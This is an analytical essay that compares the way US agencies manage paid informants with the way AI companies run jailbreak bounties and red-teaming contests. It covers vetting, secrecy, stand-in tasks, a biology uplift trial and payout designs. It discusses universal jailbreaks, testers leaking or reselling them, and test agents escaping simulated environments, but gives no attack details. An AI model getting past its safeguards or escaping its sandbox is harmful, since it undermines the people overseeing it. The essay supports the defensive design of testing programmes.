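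In 2005 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had about 4,000 active informants at any one time. Most of its written assessments of new informants omitted the required risk factors, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Drug Enforcement Administration’s Payments to Confidential Sources* (2005). They typically stated that the benefits of using the person outweighed the risks, without naming any benefits or risks. One DEA division had formally ordered its agents not to write risk assessments.

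The DEA's later checks on informants were no better. It reviewed them every quarter, but none of the reviews covered all the required factors, and most contained stock phrases such as "no changes in biographic information". Until November 2003, the agency had not reviewed its long-term informants as the guidelines required. When a committee began to do so, it read summaries instead of the files. The payments database flagged payments over the limit but did not stop them, and it was so unreliable that staff added up each informant's total by hand, sometimes after contacting several offices.

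The Inspector General's review of the FBI in the same year, which also covered the Bulger case, found at least one breach of the guidelines in 87% of the informant files it examined. A breach could be a missing form or an unauthorised crime, so the figure doesn't show how many informants were out of control. Missing forms still matter, because without them an agency has little chance of noticing which informants are out of control.

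Ten years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the written policies of eight agencies that together had used more than 16,000 informants in the 2013 financial year. GAO's *Confidential Informants* (2015) found that the agencies' policies on vetting generally matched the guidelines, but five of the eight agencies had policies that fell short on supervising informants' crimes. Of those five, the policies of the Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and the Secret Service did not mention advance written permission.

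Officials at several agencies replied that their agents followed the missing rules in practice. That may be true, but the agencies' inspectors checked agents against agency policy, so they had no reason to look for a step that the policy left out. GAO's favourable finding on vetting has a similar weakness, because GAO compared one set of documents with another. The DEA audit had already shown how far agents' conduct could differ from the rules.

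GAO also describes the case of Albert Gonzalez, who ran a scheme that stole and sold more than 40 million credit and debit card numbers while he was a Secret Service informant. Signing a statement promising not to commit unauthorised crimes did not stop him, but it made it harder for him to claim that the government had given him permission, and he pleaded guilty.

### The equivalent controls for testers

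AI companies have reinvented most of these controls, usually in a lighter form.

| Control on informants | Closest equivalent for testers |
|---|---|
| Written report on motive, honesty and record | Application form, or an invitation to someone the company already trusts |
| Instructions read aloud and acknowledged | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Committee approval for high-risk informants | Models without safeguards only for vetted testers |
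| Written permission for one kind of crime, for up to 90 days | Fixed list of forbidden questions, for a set testing period |
| Close supervision of authorised crimes | Private platform that records every message, and human supervision of AI agents |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required applicants to submit a 150-word plan and their track record. The company also invited people from a list of biological red-teamers it already trusted. A plan and a track record mainly show whether someone is good at the work. Most of the 17 factors for informants are about whether to trust the person, and a company could borrow several of them by asking applicants which other AI companies pay them, whether they sell jailbreaks elsewhere, and whether any other programme has removed them.

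Checking people by hand is slow but feasible for a fairly large group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of whether an unreleased model would help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. Staff vetted each registrant individually, and the study produced 527 usable teams. If each check took half an hour, vetting 2,000 people would take 1,000 hours. The vetting was meant to confirm that people had the right level of knowledge, which is much easier to establish than honesty.

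Dangerous applicants are probably rare, so most of the people rejected by even a good check will be harmless. Suppose 1,000 people apply and two of them would misuse what they learned. A check that catches half of the dangerous applicants and rejects 20% of the others will keep out one dangerous person and about 200 harmless ones. That trade-off is reasonable if the programme deals with biological weapons, but not if contestants are attacking a simulated shopping assistant.

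OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all communications. It makes the rules clear, so a tester who leaks a jailbreak cannot claim to have misunderstood them, but it cannot physically prevent a leak. A private platform lets the company end everyone's access on the day the programme closes, though it cannot stop a tester from photographing the screen.

### Fixed questions and unguarded models

A fixed list of questions limits what testers learn. If testers could choose their own questions, one with a working jailbreak might ask for every step in making a weapon, from curiosity or to impress the judges. The company can instead set ten questions whose answers, taken together, would not give usable instructions. It can also write the grading rubric in advance and have the platform alert staff when somebody asks about a forbidden subject that is not on the list.

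Testers working from the list will not discover a danger that the company failed to think of, and the questions may reveal which subjects worry its experts most. A universal jailbreak also remains dangerous, because a tester may later be able to use it on other forbidden questions through an ordinary account.

Gray Swan keeps models without safeguards out of its public contests. In private tests, these models are useful for measuring dangerous capabilities because testers don't have to spend weeks getting past safeguards first. They also change what can leak, because a tester gets dangerous content just by asking but learns no technique for attacking the public version. Once the company closes the tester's account, the tester can't get any more content. By contrast, someone who breaks a model with safeguards leaves with a technique that works until engineers block it.

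Organizers who test AI agents need to supervise the agent as well as the tester, because an agent that can attack simulated computers might attack real ones. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that the company and outside specialists try to break out of each simulated environment themselves. During a contest, the company looks for signs that an agent has found an unknown flaw and escaped. Contestants who ignore a misbehaving agent are banned from that contest and all later ones.

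### Harmless stand-ins

A company can avoid much of this risk by giving people a task that resembles the dangerous one but produces nothing an attacker could use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best example, a trial of whether AI would help beginners make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers could not responsibly ask beginners to make a dangerous virus, so they used tasks such as growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a modified virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes and that is not known to cause disease.

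The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants got hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, so their income did not depend on making AI look dangerous.

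The AI models had no safety classifiers, so the researchers relied on other precautions. An ethics board approved the trial. Experts in virology, biosecurity and national security advised on the design and authorised publication of the results after considering the risks. Everyone had safety training. Participants could use the AI models only during sessions and on equipment the study provided, which blocked email and messaging. They worked on the steps separately and never combined them into a complete project.

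Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

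So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result rules out a very large effect from those models on those tasks, but not a moderate one.

It also contrasts with results from tests on paper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. Nearly 90% of the beginners with AI said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Judges in a jailbreak bounty also grade written answers, so a high score may be weak evidence of what an attacker could do in a laboratory.

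One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills learned only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the records and found that bad advice was also to blame. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked, and the success rate among them was 41%.

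Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore poor evidence about current models, even though its results came out less than a year ago. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that such trials don't fit companies' release schedules. It recommends running a new one about every six months and calls the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the cost.

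A stand-in task can also mislead because it differs from the real one. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would be difficult for an attacker. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker might get much more help from AI than they did.

Participants can still learn useful skills when the product is harmless. About 95 of the 153 grew cells. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, paying beginners to practise those skills carries some risk. The risk is probably very small, since universities teach the same skills to many students every year, but the organisers of a much larger series of trials would have a reason to check participants' backgrounds.

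Stand-ins could work for jailbreaks too. A company could set up a copy of its model with classifiers that block a harmless subject, such as making cheese, as strictly as the real ones block weapons questions. Testers would try to get detailed answers about cheese, and the company's own staff would then try the successful techniques on the real safeguards. The stand-in would be good if 18 out of 20 worked, but if only two did, most of the techniques would apply only to the cheese classifiers.

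Using harmless test tasks would remove the dangerous content, but testers could still discover dangerous techniques. A tester who guessed that a winning prompt also worked on questions about weapons could immediately try it on the public model. The company would still need to keep successful techniques secret until it had blocked them, but it could open the contest to many more people without giving any of them a harmful answer.

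### Access in tiers

After a test, a company has to decide who may see the results. It can publish a general account and share the sensitive details only with people with a good reason to have them.

Researchers led by Microsoft did this for a paper in the journal *Science* in October 2025. They had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that DNA manufacturers' order-screening software sometimes missed. They worked with the software's suppliers on a fix before publishing. The paper explains the problem in general terms. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and methods and decides who may have them.

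Giving that decision to an outside body improves on an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, because a critic who wants to check Microsoft's work does not need Microsoft's permission. An AI company could deposit its jailbreak reports in the same way, so that a qualified researcher could check whether its fixes worked.

Tiers protect a secret only while people cannot work it out from the public part. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited published information. The institute expects agents to get better at this, which could make withholding a tool less effective. Jailbreaks are also hard to keep secret, because even a vague announcement that a certain kind of attack works helps other people find it.

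### The case against secrecy

A secrecy agreement that covers all communications can hide a company's failures. Suppose a tester sells a jailbreak in May and finds in August that it still works. The agreement allows the tester to tell the company again but nobody else, so the company's customers have no way to know that the weakness is still there.

The usual argument for secrecy is that publicity would help attackers. This is a good reason to keep the jailbreak technique secret and an even better reason to keep the harmful answers secret, but a weaker reason to hide the fact that a report exists. A company could let testers tell an independent body when they reported a jailbreak and whether it still works. If the company missed an agreed deadline, the body could investigate and, if necessary, disclose the delay without revealing the technique.

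Secrecy and vetting also keep out capable people. The lawyer from Melbourne who led Gray Swan's original contest might not have got through an application that asked for experience in AI, security or biology. Pliny the Liberator could have got in but refused to accept the secrecy. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found ten with private programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see. A skilled outsider would not know what those companies wanted and might not know the programmes existed.

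Most of the industry has the opposite problem of too few ways to report anything. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the companies had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. One reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session. That makes sense for a jailbreak that produces rude jokes, but one that helps someone with a weapon endangers other people.

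A secret report also doesn't help other companies whose models have the same weakness. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. A tester who wants to warn every affected company usually has to fill in a separate form for each one, and a non-disclosure agreement may forbid this.

### Legal protection and shared reports

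*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for people who report them, and a central body to pass reports to every company affected. The legal protection, known as a safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of company policies that mention AI flaws, but in only 18% of those that do not.

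A safe harbour is easy to justify for a tester who finds a weakness, reports it and stops, but harder for one who uses a jailbreak to collect 200 answers about pathogens and claims to be doing research. A company could protect testers who get only as many answers as they need to demonstrate the weakness, delete them after the company confirms receipt, and do not pass them on. It could not stop another company or a prosecutor from taking action against them.

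FLARE-AI is a working version of the shared form. A tester answers a few questions, and the system produces a report that it can send to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases at once. The tester decides who gets the report, and the system does not store it. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI with help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and consulted 49 experts.

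If a report involves sexual images of children, which can be illegal even to possess, the form stops the normal submission and tells the user which authorities to contact. Another question asks whether someone with bad intentions could exploit the flaw, but the answer only affects the next questions and the suggested recipients. These opening questions would not stop a tester from attaching a model's detailed answer about a biological weapon and sending it to everyone on the list.

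Testers could leave the model's answer out of their reports. The developer can run the tester's prompt to see the answer, so the tester only needs to add what kind of forbidden question the model answered. Companies' handling of sexual images of children is a useful precedent, because they already accept that only a few authorised people should receive such evidence.

The prompt is harder to deal with because anyone who has it can produce the answer again. If a tester sends it to 30 organisations and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. With three organisations, it is about 3%. Reports of the most serious jailbreaks should therefore go first to the affected developer and to one trusted body that can try the prompt on other companies' models. CNAS has suggested that US government agencies do this. The trusted body could then warn only the companies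 whose models failed and tell the rest that they had passed.

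## Which payout structures work better

After a company decides who may take part in a paid search and what they may see, it must decide what to pay them for. US federal agencies had to make the same decision about informants, and the Justice Department settled part of it by banning one kind of payment.

### Contingent fees for informants

The Department of Justice's 2001 guidelines barred any payment to an informant that depended on someone's conviction or punishment. The agency had to pay what it judged the information or help to be worth. A single payment above $2,500 needed a senior manager's approval, and one above $25,000 also needed approval from headquarters. Two officials had to witness every payment and record whether it was for information, services or expenses.

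This ban covered only payments that depended on a conviction or punishment, so an agency could still pay more for a tip that led to a large drug seizure. The guidelines also did not normally cover defendants who had agreed in writing to testify in return for leniency, so a prisoner could still hope for a shorter sentence after helping to convict someone else.

Courts have been more permissive about contingent fees. In *Williamson v. United States* (1962), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed convictions for dealing in illegal whiskey because an agent had promised an informant $200 for catching one named man and $100 for another. The judges feared that such a deal would tempt an informant to frame the targets or provoke the crime. The same court overruled that decision in *United States v. Cervantes-Pacheco* (1987), reasoning that a witness who hopes for a shorter sentence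 has at least as strong a motive to lie, and courts had always let such witnesses testify. It therefore allowed informants on contingent fees to testify if prosecutors disclosed the deal and did not knowingly use false testimony, the defence could cross-examine the informant, and the judge warned the jury about paid witnesses.

These conditions protect a defendant only if learning about the money makes jurors more sceptical, and in most experiments with mock jurors it did not. The Justice Department's rule is safer because it removes some of the motive to lie instead of relying on a jury to notice the lie.

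The rule rests on the principle that a buyer should pay for information that proves correct when checked, not for the outcome the buyer wants. A company pays a jailbreak bounty only if the jailbreak works, but the bounty mostly follows this principle because the company can rerun the prompt before paying. A bonus for concluding that a model is safe, or that it is too dangerous to release, would violate the principle. For a similar reason, Clymer and colleagues recommend that contract testers own no shares in the developer, since shareholders gain when a model goes on sale.

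### Pay for time

Testers paid a wage earn the same whether or not they find anything, so they have little reason to invent or exaggerate findings, or to push a model into misbehaving to win a prize. They also have no reason to save a jailbreak for a later round, unless they want to make the work last. The company can hire a few people it trusts, which limits how far a technique spreads. But these testers depend on the company for their next contract, so they may hesitate to bring it bad news.

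With wages, the company also has to pay for unsuccessful searches. People spent roughly 3,000 hours on Anthropic's closed test, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, that work would have cost about $300,000.

Under a bounty, testers bear that cost. The $55,000 Anthropic paid in its later open test averages about $15 an hour for the 339 people who passed at least one question, and no more than $5.50 an hour for everyone who tried. Few experts would work for that unless they enjoyed the challenge, wanted the credit, or thought their chances were much better than average.

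Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the amount of risk they demonstrate, and pay members of the public only for results. To keep contractors from getting bored and giving up, the developer also drops those who do much worse than the rest. Comparing contractors with one another is fairer than setting a fixed target, because they all face the same safeguards and nobody loses a job just because the safeguards are good. But contractors who compete for places have a reason to hide useful ideas from their colleagues, and the bonus brings back some of the temptation to exaggerate. The proposal is part of a hypothetical example, and nobody appears to have tested it.

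### One prize for the first finder

OpenAI's original GPT-5.5 bounty offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Paying only the first finder limits the company's costs and encourages testers to report quickly, because waiting a week might mean losing the prize. It also encourages them to submit before they have checked their work, and in a contest about a model's tendencies, it favours whoever provokes the model hardest and soonest.

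The biggest problem with an open contest is that testers who succeed but don't win may sell what they found. If 20 testers find the same jailbreak, one wins the prize and the other 19 have a working technique that the company won't buy. Selling it elsewhere would risk only their reputation and any penalty under a secrecy agreement.

The company could pay the runners-up a smaller amount. With a budget of $50,000, it might give $31,000 to the first finder and $1,000 to each of the other 19. In return it would get their silence, at least for a while, and evidence about how easily people rediscover the jailbreak. But the winner could pass the jailbreak to friends so that they could each claim $1,000, which would spread it further. To prevent this, the company could pay runners-up only if its logs showed them developing the technique through a series of failed attempts.

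In July 2026, OpenAI raised the reward to $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" on either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. It did not say whether it would pay only the first person to find one, or whether it would pay several people for the same jailbreak.

### Pay per distinct finding

Paying for every finding encourages testers to report all their jailbreaks, including minor ones, but also to count one jailbreak as several. At $5,000 per jailbreak, someone with five variants of one idea earns $25,000 by submitting them separately and $5,000 by submitting them together. Of these structures, paying for every finding is the closest to Hanoi's payments for rat tails. It also rewards anyone who can produce plausible reports with little effort, as curl and GitHub found.

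Google deals with splitting by counting underlying problems instead of reports. Its engineers pass each issue in a report to the team responsible for the product, and merge issues that have the same cause. Most reports don't lead to any confirmed problem.

An AI company could do something similar by paying once for everything that a single fix blocks, then paying again if anyone, including the original finder, gets past the fix with a variant. Testers would have less reason to keep variants for the next round, as long as the company paid more for them now than the testers expected to earn by waiting. The company would also have a reason to fix the whole family of jailbreaks, because a narrow patch would cost it several more rewards.

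Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw is harder for jailbreaks than for ordinary software. An engineer can usually point to the faulty line of code that two software reports have in common. But two jailbreaks may stop working after the same retraining even though they exploited different weaknesses, and the testers who found them could fairly complain if they had to share one reward.

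### Pay scaled to severity

The best evidence on what higher rewards achieve comes from Google's software bounties. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main programme, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most important systems, known as Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months that began with it. The data came from Google's internal records and covered 957 flaws from 487 people, after merging duplicates and leaving out flaws found through special grants and events.

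The programme received about 48 flaws a month after the reward increase, up 37% from 35 before. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the number might have been growing anyway. After accounting for the existing trend, the researchers estimated a jump of 10 flaws a month in July 2024, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 28, so the higher rewards may have had no effect on the total. The overall rise also disappeared when they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the programme's findings.

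The results were clearer for some of the most valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues calculated an elasticity for each type of flaw, the percentage change in the number found divided by the percentage change in the average reward. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the average reward goes with doubling the number of flaws found.

| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
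|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Exceptional report ("high merit") | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Most important systems (Tier 0) | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The Tier 0 figure rests on very few cases. The study's percentages imply about six such flaws in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. Tier 0 was the only one of these types to show a statistically significant sudden jump, so the rise is probably real, but its exact size is very uncertain.

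Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers responded much more strongly for high-value flaws, but only two of their three measures support this. On the third, severity, the number of severe flaws rose hardly any faster than the total number of flaws for the same increase in pay. One likely reason is that a flaw's tier depends on the system it affects, while its severity depends on what an attacker could do with it. Google had raised its rewards according to the system, and researchers moved to the better-paid systems. The share of flaws in Tier 2, a less important group, fell by about half. A company that raises its rewards should therefore expect more of whatever the rewards are based on, which may differ from what it wants.

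Google's monthly spending on rewards rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, estimated by multiplying the number of flaws by the average reward. If the higher rewards accounted for all the additional flaws, each one cost Google about $11,500, more than seven times the old average reward of $1,507. That could still be good value, since one serious flaw in a system used around the world might do far more damage.

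About as many new people joined each month under the higher rewards as before, but a small group of them were unusually productive. None of that group had moved from Google's other programmes. Some may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report flaws they happen to come across, so the size of the reward matters little to them, while a few professionals go where the rewards are higher.

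If jailbreak testers behave in the same way, a larger reward need not spread techniques to many more people, although it might attract a few who are very good at finding them. But the study ended before AI tools changed bug hunting, and today a larger reward might also attract thousands of people who have an AI write their reports. Google has since changed its programmes again. SecurityWeek reports that it is restructuring its rewards to focus on complex memory-safety flaws, which are errors in how a program uses memory. It has also temporarily stopped accepting reports about product flaws through its open-source programme, one of the two that Wang and colleagues used for comparison.

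When companies pay for jailbreaks by severity, testers earn more for more harmful answers, so they have a reason to seek out the most dangerous content they can get and to describe it as alarmingly as possible. This danger is mostly absent when paying for ordinary software bugs. Independent grading and a fixed list of questions would limit both problems. In contests to find tendencies such as deception, paying by severity also rewards the most elaborate attempts to provoke the behavior, unless the company reruns the task without the tester's encouragement.

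### Pay for novelty

Testers who read the same posts and try the same tricks waste much of the money a company spends on them. One remedy is to pay more for findings that differ from earlier ones. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two experiments on this, with 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July. The paper is a draft, with several tables and sections still missing, so the results could change.

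The participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They tried to make a small, older chatbot produce harassing messages. Software scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harassment. It also scored how much the reply differed in meaning from every earlier message, so a reply about sport would count as new if everyone else had written about politics. One group received a bonus based on the harassment score alone, while the other saw both scores and received a bonus based on the two multiplied together.

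The experiments differed only in how they scored novelty. In April the score ranged from 0 to 1, so people in the novelty group could earn no more than the others for an equally harassing reply. In July it ranged from 1 to 2, so they earned at least as much.

Paying for novelty widened the search. The novelty group's messages to the chatbot were slightly more varied and covered different subjects from the other group's. But the chatbot's replies were not consistently more varied, and the novelty group was worse at getting harassing ones. Rehse and colleagues measured success by harassment multiplied by novelty, which the novelty group had an incentive to maximise. The group paid only for harassment still scored higher in both experiments (p = 0.025 and 0.037). Rehse and colleagues think participants struggled to pursue two goals at once.

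For the same bonus money, the novelty group produced more novel harm than the other group in April but less in July, probably mostly because the payment formulas differed. If the full bonus is £1 and a reply scores 0.8 for harassment and 0.5 for novelty, the group paid only for harassment gets 80p in both experiments. The novelty group gets 40p for the same reply in April and £1.20 in July, when the novelty score counts as 1.5. Novelty pay would therefore have looked efficient in April and wasteful in July even if both groups had written identical messages. This problem does not affect the finding that novelty pay lowered the harm people found.

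The participants were beginners who spent about half an hour on a weak model. An expert who works for weeks on a biological jailbreak may handle two goals better. When Rehse and colleagues looked only at replies above a minimum level of harassment, their draft reports that the novelty group's replies were more novel at every level they tried, and at some levels the group also did better on the combined measure. This suggests that a company should first require a finding to meet a fixed standard, then pay extra if it is new. A bounty for universal jailbreaks already has such a standard, because the jailbreak has to get the model to answer every question.

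A novelty bonus would discourage people from selling the same idea repeatedly, provided the company can recognise a new idea. The software in these experiments compared subjects and wording, so an old technique applied to a new subject might have scored well. Showing testers a live score also gives away information, because a tester who gets a low score for an unusual idea learns that somebody else has already tried it, and may guess that it works.

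### Partial awards and OpenAI's payout record

A tester whose jailbreak gets four of five questions answered has found something useful but has not met the standard. OpenAI may pay for such partial wins at its discretion, which gives testers a reason to report a near miss instead of keeping it until they can improve it. Because there is no published list of smaller prizes, testers also can't design submissions to fit one.

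Discretionary awards leave testers unsure what they will get. Suppose someone with a near miss thinks there is a 30% chance that the company will pay $5,000 and a 70% chance that it will pay nothing. Reporting it to the company is worth $1,500 on average, so a definite offer of $2,000 from another buyer would be more attractive. Testers who depend on a manager's goodwill for their awards may also avoid findings that would embarrass that manager.

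A company can make discretionary awards more attractive to testers by building a record of generous ones. OpenAI's public safety programme has not yet done this. Soon after its launch in March 2026, it had rewarded two findings at an average of $500, according to Quinn, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT. By June it had rewarded six, and the average for recent awards had fallen to $250. These figures affect how far a tester will trust the company to judge a finding's value, even though they are not prices for jailbreaks.

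*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* offers several explanations and considers it most likely that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. It also suggests that too few people may know about the programme, or that the company may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI does not publish what it has accepted or rejected. It could publish a short description of each decision, leaving out the technique, so that testers could see whether similar findings earned similar amounts.

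OpenAI's security bounty, which covers ordinary software flaws, shows that a maximum reward is a poor guide to what people earn. In April 2023, just after the programme opened, Fortune (2023) reported 14 findings and an average payment of $1,287.50. OpenAI raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, as OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced. About a year later, the programme had rewarded 417 findings, but Quinn gives the average over the latest three months as $590.95, less than half the 2023 figure. The average may have fallen because people found the worst flaws early and left mostly minor ones, so the drop doesn't prove that OpenAI became less generous.

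The increase in November 2026 should make more difference to ordinary participants. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the payout ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. High-quality reports now earn more, and OpenAI says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the flaw and develop a fix. Paying extra for such reports is close to the principle behind the informant rule, because the company pays for evidence it can check.

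OpenAI also promised that anyone who had received a bounty in the previous 30 days would get the difference if the new rates were higher, and that reports still waiting for a decision would get the new rates automatically. Making such a promise in advance would reduce the incentive to hold a finding until the price goes up. OpenAI announced nothing similar when it doubled its biological bounty in July, so a tester who had reported a universal jailbreak in June might have earned $25,000 more by waiting a few weeks.

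The new loyalty scheme in OpenAI's security programme has five tiers, with larger bonuses in the higher ones. A tester in the top tier has more to lose by leaking a finding, but also has more reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and so not to complain publicly if the company is slow to fix something.

### Deposits and penalties

A large enough deposit makes false reports unprofitable, as calculated earlier. It doesn't stop a tester from selling a real jailbreak twice or saving a variant for later, because those findings pass the company's checks and the tester gets the deposit back. The deposit also gives the company a small financial reason to reject reports.

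Clymer and colleagues discuss another way to penalize wrong answers, a test in which red-teamers who don't know the correct answers lose heavily for each wrong submission. The penalty is realistic because an attacker who followed wrong instructions would lose time. It would also stop red-teamers from using the grader to discover which answers are good. But it works only if they don't know the answers, and a red-teamer who stays with a company for several rounds will eventually see the same questions again.

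For their main example, Clymer and colleagues chose a gentler rule, which they say Anthropic used in a recent bounty. Testers may make any number of submissions without a penalty, but only one every five minutes, which limits each person to 12 guesses an hour. The rule probably deters casual spam without burdening honest testers, though it does little against someone who is patient or has several accounts.

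### Holding back part of the reward

A holdback is the part of a reward that the company pays later, and only if the finding has not leaked. It is meant to deter people from also selling the finding to someone else, which an ordinary reward does not do.

Let S again be the value of a second sale and p the chance that the company traces the leak to the tester, and let B be the holdback. If the tester has nothing else to lose, the sale is unprofitable when

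pB > S, or B > S/p.

If a second sale is worth $30,000 and the company traces half of all leaks, the holdback has to exceed $30,000 ÷ 0.5 = $60,000 to deter the sale, which is more than OpenAI's entire $50,000 biological bounty. Even if OpenAI held back the full bounty until it was sure that nothing had leaked, a dishonest tester would gain $30,000 from the sale and lose $25,000 on average, for a net gain of $5,000.

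The result depends heavily on how often the company can trace a leak.

| Chance of tracing a leak | Holdback needed to deter a $30,000 sale |
|---|---|
| 10% | $300,000 |
| 25% | $120,000 |
| 50% | $60,000 |
| 75% | $40,000 |
| 90% | $33,333 |

Tracing half of all leaks is probably optimistic, and the company may sometimes blame an honest tester when someone else has found the same jailbreak. Suppose an honest tester has a 10% chance of losing the holdback this way. Selling the jailbreak then raises that chance by only 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50%, so the holdback has to exceed $30,000 ÷ 0.4 = $75,000 to deter a sale. If OpenAI held back its whole $50,000 reward, honest testers would lose $5,000 on average, and some might decide not to take part.

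A holdback works better when the tester also has future income at stake. If a leaker has a 50% chance of being caught and would then lose $20,000 of later work as well as a $50,000 holdback, the average loss is $35,000 and the $30,000 sale is no longer profitable. OpenAI's loyalty tiers could have this effect on security testers who expect to come back.

The timing of the payment matters as much as the amount. A tester could sell the jailbreak after being paid, so the company should not pay the holdback until it has fixed the weakness. By then the jailbreak may be nearly worthless to another buyer. The rules also need a final payment date, because otherwise a company that never fixed the weakness would never have to pay. An outside body should hold the money and decide whether a leak has occurred, because the company saves up to $50,000 whenever it blames the tester for one.

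Holdbacks also affect only the people who win. In Anthropic's open test, 339 people got at least one answer that the grader judged harmful, but only four teams received any money. A holdback would have given the rest no reason to keep those answers to themselves. It also would not deter someone who wanted to use a dangerous answer and did not care about the reward.

A company therefore can't rely on money alone to keep a serious jailbreak secret. Raising the reward from $50,000 to $100,000 and holding all of it back would deter the $30,000 sale if the company traced half of all leaks, but not if it traced a quarter. Fixing jailbreaks within days lowers the sale price, S, for every tester, including those who won nothing. Admitting fewer people and logging what they do raises the chance of tracing a leak, p, because the company has fewer suspects and better records. For jailbreaks that could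 help someone make a biological weapon, these measures probably protect the public better than a larger reward would.

### The structures compared

For dangerous subjects, the most promising arrangement is to pay a small vetted group a wage plus a fixed bonus for each underlying weakness the company confirms, with a holdback on the bonus until the weakness is fixed. For harmless subjects, where a leak matters less, a company can save money by paying only for results. No published study appears to have compared these structures in a real jailbreak bounty, so this judgement is based largely on reasoning about incentives.

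In the table, E marks an effect supported by evidence from informants, other public rewards, software bounties or experiments, and R marks an effect supported only by reasoning. A dash means that a large effect seems unlikely, also based only on reasoning.

| Structure | False or inflated findings | Provoked misbehaviour | Divided loyalty | Keeping the problem alive | Risk of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
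| Pay for time | Limits (E) | Limits (R) | Worsens (R) | Mixed: no reason to save findings, but a reason to prolong the work (R) | Limits (R) |
| One prize for the first finder | Worsens (R) | Worsens (R) | Worsens among runners-up (R) | Mixed: faster reports, but variants kept for later (R) | Worsens (R) |
| Pay per distinct finding | Worsens (E) | Worsens (R) | – | Worsens (E), unless the company pays once per fix (R) | Worsens (R) |
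| Pay scaled to severity | Mixed: more high-value findings (E), but more exaggeration (R) | Worsens (R) | – | – | Worsens (R) |
| Pay for novelty | Worsens: more weak findings among beginners (E) | – | – | Limits repeat sales of one idea (R) | Worsens if testers see live scores (R) |
| Partial awards at the company's discretion | – | – | Worsens (R) | Limits hoarding of near misses (R) | Mixed: depends on whether testers trust the company to pay (R) |
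| Deposits | Limits (R) | – | – | – | – |
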